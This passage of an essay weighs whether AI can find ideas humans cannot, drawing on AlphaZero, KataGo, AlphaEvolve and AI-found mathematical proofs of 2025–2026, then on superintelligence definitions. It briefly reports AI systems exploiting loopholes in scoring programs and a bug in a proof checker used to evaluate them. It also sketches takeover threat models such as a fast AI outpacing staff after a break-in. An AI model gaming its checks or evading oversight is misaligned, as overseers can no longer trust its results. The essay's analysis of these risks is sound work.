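Stockfish at that time evaluated positions by features that human experts had chosen, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of this kind for Go, so programs had to learn them. The result is the value network, which contains intermediate criteria for telling a promising position from a poor one. AlphaZero developed these criteria from wins, draws and losses alone. This is a working example of a fixed final criterion producing new standards, as AIXI would in theory.

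Many of these standards are familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside the network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. AlphaZero also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go in the same way and rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 47 hours of training, the program most often played a corner sequence common among professionals, and later preferred a new variation. People and machines that pursue the same goal seem to arrive at many of the same ideas, but the machines then go further.

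### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone so unconventionally that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win. Google put the probability that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

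The hard part of finding move 37, which people often cite as an idea no human would have had, was seeing that it was good. A Go player has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from, and a beginner could list them all. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself, since human games would have taught it that people don't play there. The post adds that another training run might have missed that value by never exploring such moves.

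The probability also measures only how unusual the move was. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, and it led to his only win.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has chess concepts that people lack, can people learn them? Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for new ones as follows:

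1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and selected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Whatever explained the difference was something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the chosen line the higher score at every step. If the network's activity is (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in a rejected one, the weights (0, 1, 0) will do, because they give scores of 5 and 1.
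3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They kept a concept if training on some of these positions helped the student with others, and helped more than training on random positions did.
4. They tested whether each concept was new, by trying to rebuild its weights from patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, and then from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that were left.

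AlphaZero's games gave some reason to expect new concepts. In one of the network's later layers, positions from those games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity, while the same number of positions from human games produced 7,857.

Each grandmaster first tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

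| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then moved the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the opposing king, which let AlphaZero give up its queen several moves later for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this way was a surprise.

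In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to which positions. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and active pieces. Some of the difference may not come from understanding. People get tired and play against the clock, so they often choose a safe move, or one that a human opponent will find hard to answer. AlphaZero's training didn't reward it for choosing either kind of move.

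The results suggest that people can learn at least some of these concepts, but the evidence is limited. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied solutions to random positions would have helped to rule this out, but the study made that comparison only for the student network.

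The study also couldn't have found a limit to what humans can understand. The teachability test removed any concept that the student network couldn't learn, and those are the concepts to examine for signs of cognitive closure. The student was a version of AlphaZero, so a person might be able to learn a concept that it couldn't, or be unable to learn one that it could. Schut and colleagues report that 97.6 per cent of concepts were eliminated when they chose a student that didn't already know the material, but they never tried to teach most of those concepts, so the figure doesn't measure how many were unteachable.

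### Go players after AlphaGo

Much more evidence comes from professional Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score each one. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's move gave 52 per cent, the human's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the 3-point difference.

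The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues found that players also became more inventive, departing earlier in each game from every sequence previously played in their records. Before AlphaGo, the new moves that first departed from these sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

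The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues can't prove that the programs caused the change, but its timing after such a long flat period makes other explanations less likely. KataGo may also overrate players who adopted its style of play.

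Superhuman play in board games is good evidence that AI can find ideas that people could understand but weren't finding. Professionals had spent their careers looking for better moves, motivated by strong rivals and prize money. Once they could study the programs' play, they improved within a few years, which suggests that they had been capable of playing better moves all along.

### Perfect play that nobody can explain

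For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings, computers have worked out perfect play. The results are stored in endgame tablebases, which give the outcome of every position and a best move. Programmers build them by working backwards:

1. List every possible position and mark those in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if any move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
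3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Players have learned some useful things from tablebases. For more than a century, experts thought that a king and two bishops generally couldn't beat a king and knight, until a computer showed in 1983 that they usually can. But some tablebase wins take hundreds of moves and follow no plan anyone can recognise. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands one 243-move sequence no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

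The tablebase is a list of answers produced by a simple method that involves no understanding of why the moves win, so these wins don't by themselves show that there are ideas beyond human understanding. There may be no explanation of the wins much shorter than the list itself, as with the complex patterns that Noah Smith describes, or a short explanation may exist that nobody has found. To show that humans have missed an idea, someone would need a machine that used such an explanation to play well without looking up the answers.

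### Simple tricks that beat the best programs

Superhuman programs also make mistakes that an ordinary player wouldn't. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. The program learned to lure KataGo into building a group of stones in a ring, then surround and capture the group. This worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

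KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but this didn't solve the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's network from December 2023. The developer added more examples in February 2024, but another version of the attack won 56 per cent of games against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The researchers say that humans can easily handle all of these positions.

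The value network is therefore better than human judgement on positions that normally arise, but much worse on some that rarely do. Self-play didn't correct the error, presumably because KataGo seldom attacked itself this way. More search didn't either. Choosing the best of many answers with an imperfect judge carries the same danger.

A machine discovered the attack after people had played against strong Go programs for years without finding it. A human then understood it well enough to use it.

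### What carries over to other problems

AlphaGo's methods carry over best to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often test each attempt. AlphaProof, which Hassabis describes as AlphaGo's most direct descendant, combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better code in a similar way.

Most research has no such test. The value network could learn from 30 million positions because each came from a finished game with a known winner. Nobody can run 30 million clinical trials, and a simulation of patients would be useful only as far as it resembled real ones. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was the right strength at every stage. Scientific problems don't start easy and get harder as the scientist improves.

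Errors are also harder to notice when no rule determines who has won. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, the final score reveals the mistake, even if its value network had confidently predicted a win. A program that judged theories by how interesting they seemed could be just as wrong, but no final score would reveal it. If researchers gave it a substitute score, such as citations, it might learn to exploit that score, much as the attacking program exploited KataGo.

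Hassabis thinks true invention would require an AI to create a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. Part of this looks achievable with existing methods. A program could generate thousands of sets of rules, learn each game by playing against itself, and keep the games in which neither side has an unfair advantage and players continue to improve for a long time. But a game could pass both tests and still be dull, so developers would have to decide what else to measure.

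## How AI systems found their mathematical results of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. What we can conclude from these results about machine thinking depends on who chose the problem, where the decisive idea came from, who or what checked the result, and how well people now understand it.

### Proposing programs and scoring them

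Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It works in a simple loop:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a first solution, which can be poor.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs it has found so far and shows them to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. It runs each changed program and scores the result.
4. It saves the best programs, along with some that are different from them, and goes back to step 2.

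In AlphaEvolve, a person chooses the problem and the criterion for success, a language model generates candidate programs, and an ordinary program evaluates them. AlphaEvolve saves some unusual programs as well as the best-scoring ones, so it can develop a mediocre program into a better one.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The most famous improvement is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in school needs 8 multiplications for two-by-two matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, and applying his method twice handles four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

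The loop's results are only as reliable as its scoring program. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring. For instance, if the program tested a condition only at sample points, a solution could break the condition between those points.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Since 25 equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0², each point in a grid with spacing 1/5 has 12 others at distance 1, except near the edge. That makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each point has 32 such partners, which makes about 16n pairs. Larger grids allow even better spacings, and the number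 of pairs grows as

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. But the exponent sinks back towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, the researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work on its own.

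The model's construction comes from algebraic number theory. A grid point can be written as a single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Number theorists also study larger number systems, which behave like grids in many dimensions. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shortened version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

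1. Take a number system in which each number has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a position in a plane. Keep the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of zero.
2. Find the special numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of these to a number moves every coordinate by one unit.
3. Keep only the first coordinate of each number. The result is a set of points in a plane, with many pairs exactly one unit apart.
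4. Repeat with number systems that have more and more coordinates.

Suppose each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of partners per point by 2. Then n = 100^f, each point has about 2^f partners, and there are about ½ × 200^f pairs, which is ½ × n^1.15. The exponent stays at 1.15 however large f gets, and any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. The real gain is much smaller than in this example. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that an exponent of 1.014 is possible, and n^1.014 overtakes the plain grid's 2n only at about 3 × 10^21 points.

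Erdős had kept one number system and let the grid grow, while the model kept the size of the grid's window fixed and changed the number system. Sawin explains why people were unlikely to find the model's approach. The natural way to generalise Erdős's method is to pick one larger number system and let the grid grow there. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound, whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of different systems would help.

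### What nine mathematicians made of the proof

Alon and colleagues checked the proof themselves, and each wrote a separate assessment. They agree that it is impressive but differ about why.

Arul Shankar thinks current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He read the model's written reasoning and found that the model spent most of its time looking for a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. So the model must have judged its own attempts without a proof checker, before any person saw them. This counts against the view that language models can generate ideas but cannot judge them.

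Thomas Bloom says a human would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's version, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her comment is easier to make after seeing the answer. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

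Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a sequence of hints, encoded as k bits, that lets them work out the rest in time t. The difficulty is then the smallest possible value of

2^k + t.

The first term appears because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. This is much like Levin's search, except that the searcher starts with an expert's knowledge. Gowers thinks the hints for this proof would be fairly short. They might tell the expert to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try increasingly large number systems while keeping the primes involved small.

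The first hint would have given Gowers more than one bit of information, even though the only options were to prove the conjecture or disprove it, because he had never thought of disproving it. Someone who gives a conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false gains log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, from learning that it is false. A searcher who doesn't share the common belief starts with an advantage on the problems where that belief is wrong.

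Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a machine coming across a counterexample by trying many things, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. In Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody had used them before.

This is good evidence that AI can find ideas that people could understand but had not found. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. But most of them were trying to prove the conjecture, so people had looked less hard for this particular idea than one might assume from the eighty years the problem was open. The case is poor evidence for an idea beyond human reach. Victor Wang says the proof takes only a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in number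 theory, and Sawin soon simplified it by using one prime where the model had used many.

Wood also points out that a published success doesn't show how often AI produces convincing but false proofs. That rate affects how efficient the search was, but not whether it succeeded.

### A counterexample that fits in three lines

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials, formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points at all end up in the same place, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

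In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model worked on the problem during the football World Cup final, and that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested it. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
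- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the three points by hand in a few minutes, though the determinant takes a little longer. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in the proof checker Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others confirmed it in Lean.

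Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of a typical map of this size is a polynomial with 1,330 coefficients, and all but one of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 in total.

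That doesn't mean the model understood why the example works. A searcher that tried only highly symmetrical maps would face far fewer separate conditions than Tao counted. But choosing which symmetrical maps to try depends on the search prior, so either way the model seems to have searched well and not just fast.

Mathematicians soon found an explanation. Tao's version starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But if the linear polynomial's root is well away from the quadratic's two roots, that root can still be identified after small changes to both polynomials. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, once a rule fixes how the two polynomials are scaled.

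This already has the two properties that a counterexample needs. The remaining difficulty is that the pairs don't form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that a well-chosen slice of them does, after a polynomial change of coordinates. He can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Within days, people understood nearly all of an idea that they had missed for 87 years. The ingredients were old, and a good student could follow most of Tao's account. One part still looks like a miracle to Tao. He can check every line of it but cannot fully explain it, though a better explanation may be found. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

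### Results that no single example could prove

In October and November 2026, OpenAI's models proved that certain things never happen. This is harder than disproving a conjecture because it can't be done with a lucky guess.

One of them shows that the work of multiplying matrices of width n can't grow more slowly than n^2.25. The exponent is 3 for the school method and log₂ 7, or about 2.81, for Strassen's. Using AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications repeatedly would lower it only to log₄ 48, or about 2.79. Mathematicians had already lowered the exponent to about 2.37 with methods that save work only on enormous matrices, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

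In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that outside researchers have since independently proved this result. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

AlphaEvolve could in principle have found a faster method by proposing and scoring candidates, but it could not have found the lower bound that way, because the bound has to rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Before November, no one had proved even that the exponent was greater than 2. Gowers was relieved in May that AI had found an example and not a proof, but that reason for relief no longer applied about six months later.

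People chose this problem too. It arose from Strassen's discovery in 1969, and several generations of computer scientists worked on it. Outsiders quickly proved the faster method themselves, which suggests that its ideas were within their grasp. It is too early to say the same of the lower bound.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture of 1991, which is about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. In November a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

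### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these problems. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the prime numbers to a function called zeta, and conjectured that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the primes are spread as evenly as they could be. A standard formula then estimates the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, to within about 1.1 million. The hypothesis guarantees similar accuracy for numbers of any size.

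Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude since early October. His four-page statement describes how they found it, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives the fullest report.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution of the equation. If its degree is 1,000 and it vanishes ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions, because a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree. The method uses derivatives to show that the polynomial vanishes repeatedly. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over to them.

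Alpöge says he found that a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the derivatives. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude proposed a length of the square root of X, where X is a quantity in the argument. Alpöge writes that he steered the research towards a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He isn't an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, and warns that his summary of it might make no sense.

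On this account, Alpöge had the first decisive idea and Claude contributed some of the later ones. But the account comes from Alpöge himself, who works for the company that makes Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some mathematicians see the result as "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could have discovered alone. Nobody knows, though, whether Claude could have started without Alpöge's idea, or whether Alpöge could have finished without Claude if he had worked for ten more years.

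Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he doesn't think any human was close to finding this proof. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) also quotes him as expecting simpler ways to prove it. However, hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without any AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, a human found a proof at about the same time as the AI, and in far fewer pages.

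Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a connection, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old. But a connection can be as hard to find as a new theory. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compares a proof that people understand to a Rosetta Stone, because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

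### Checking seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof in Lean rather than as a paper because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whatever the proof is about and whoever wrote it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the final theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

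Sutherland also ran checkers that other people had written independently. One of them, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in about three and a quarter minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. This guarantee matters because Lean has had bugs. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result as correct.

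Proof checkers confirm finished discoveries, and they also let a machine build much longer arguments than it otherwise could. If an author makes an undetected mistake in an average of one file out of 100,000, an argument of 175,187 files has only about a 17 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. With a checker, the author can correct each file before building on it, so even a fairly careless author can produce a very long, correct proof.

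Claude's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much AI systems can do without a new idea. The theorem was proved in the 1990s, and Anthropic says that only the checking was new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a group of AI agents finished in 11 days, with very little human direction, and produced about 13 million lines. The same agents had failed before they had a platform for coordinating their work. Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising the theorem by hand, looked for signs of cheating because the system might have exploited a bug in Lean.

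In discovery, the checker tests only whether a proof is valid. Claude therefore didn't need a new standard for success while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but it had to judge in some other way which of two unfinished approaches looked more promising.

### How far people have got in understanding it

Nobody can yet explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he trusts the computer but doesn't understand the argument and will have to do the work himself, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, expects real understanding to take a long time.

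This proof may be within human grasp, although it might look like the first good candidate for an idea that isn't. It is only two weeks old, and a version roughly 230 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed both versions by computer, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he has published a draft explanation of the methods. Most of the original length evidently wasn't needed. At 50 lines a page, the shorter version would fill about 1,500 pages, which most people could read, even if they wouldn't want to.

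People also understood the unit distance proof well enough to simplify it and the Jacobian example well enough to rebuild most of it from familiar ideas. Each such success rules out one candidate for an idea outside human reach. It doesn't prove that people will be able to understand every future result, and they may stop trying if machines produce results faster than anyone can digest them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study worries that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding. Losing that practice would not be a sign of cognitive closure.

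### Whether AI has posed a question or formed a concept

All four major results answered questions that humans had asked, and three of those questions had been open for more than half a century before anyone used a language model. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through lists of open problems and keeping whichever ones they solve. People usually pick a few questions they are curious about and try to understand them deeply. Running through lists brings far more attention to open problems, but only to those that someone has already listed.

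The closest case to an exception came in August 2026, when Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to behave as the hypothesis requires from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request. Claude at first expressed doubt about the finding, then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude had gone through about 650 failed ideas with little human guidance.

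Sutherland told Axios in *AI is changing math* (2026) that this showed AI doing interesting research, not just solving problems that people give it. Claude chose to pursue something other than what it had been asked for, and recognised that the result was worth writing up. But mathematicians had been improving the same figure for decades, so Claude picked an existing question rather than inventing one.

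New concepts are harder to identify. The unit distance proof changed which quantity stays fixed and which one varies, but Shankar says part of this change is already familiar in some areas of number theory. In September OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes fluid problem with a method called forcing, which adds an outside push to the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked on related problems with Alpöge, insists that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit for the key ideas.

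An idea built from known ingredients can still be original, since human mathematicians also build mostly on earlier work. Gowers expects AI to become good fairly soon at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He also thinks any remaining human advantage in mathematics is almost certainly a matter of degree.

The Riemann proof is the most promising place to look for a new concept. Its code relies only on Mathlib, so it has to define everything else it uses, and Claude probably wrote most of those definitions. Many will be bookkeeping that people remove as they simplify the argument. If one remains and helps with other problems, it would be a much clearer case of a machine contributing a concept than anything in the results so far.

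## What claims of superintelligence need to be true

A machine that never contributed a new concept to mathematics might still be a superintelligence, depending on what the word means. People who warn about superintelligence, or plan to build it, rarely say how it would be superior. Some of their claims require only more speed and more copies, while others require better search and judgement. A few seem to require thoughts that humans cannot have.

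### What well-known claims assert

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in May 2023 that digital minds have an advantage because many copies can learn separately and share what they learn instantly. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Hinton's point would hold even if each copy could think only what a human could.

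In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI. No single system would have to be cleverer than a typical person, but computing power would have to keep growing and the systems would have to work well together. They also consider a stricter definition, on which an ASI does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Even this doesn't require ideas that are closed to humans, because people might just be too slow to add anything.

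*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is about results, so a machine could meet it through speed, better judgement or ideas beyond human reach. Only Bostrom's comparison between humans and other animals suggests that a superintelligence might have ideas that humans cannot reach.

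Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every problem of predicting events and steering them towards a goal. That definition is mainly about search and judgement. Yudkowsky also stressed speed in *Time* magazine in March 2023, when he asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people.

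Other claims are too vague to sort. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls realising in 2023 that people would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman's phrase sounds like a claim about closed ideas, but it could also describe systems that people haven't had time to study.

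### Whether the danger depends on closed ideas

Some people think an AI could be dangerous through the quantity of its thinking alone, even if humans could understand all of its ideas. Suppose a company takes three days to respond to a break-in by an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than its staff. The AI gets the equivalent of 300 days to plan its next steps. The staff could understand every step, but not in time to stop the AI.

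Breadth of knowledge could have a similar effect. A plan that combines chemistry, law and software normally needs several specialists, who have to explain their subjects to one another. One AI could know all three. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an AI that quickly deploys an organism that kills everyone, even though it can't develop truly new theories or keep itself running for more than a year. He finds this more realistic than the idea that AI will end up only slightly ahead of people.

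The opposing view is that existing engineering methods are the right response to a machine that makes familiar mistakes faster. In the account that proposes eight modes of intelligence, for example, such a machine would be better equipped than people but not a new kind of thinker. It would misread instructions, exploit loopholes and make mistakes, as people and programs already do. Engineers deal with these faults by testing systems, limiting what they can access and keeping independent backups. Airliners already have automatic protections for emergencies that develop faster than a pilot can think.

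But unlike airliners, AI agents can search for gaps in their own safety checks, and some have found and exploited a bug in the proof checker used to evaluate them. Engineers also made flying safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the early accidents and have time to apply the lessons. So familiar engineering may be the right approach but still come too late.

A fast system could be dangerous without closed ideas, but it would also need access to something important and a cause for doing harm, such as a badly chosen goal, a malicious user or an accident. Closed ideas would change which safeguards work. Making a fast system wait for approval gives people time to understand its plan, but waiting is useless if they could never understand it.

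### Ants who want help from humans

Conitzer's main argument is about machines that are to humans roughly as humans are to ants. He expects such a machine to have options that people could never have thought of and that human concepts describe poorly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them and asks what the ants would count as success.

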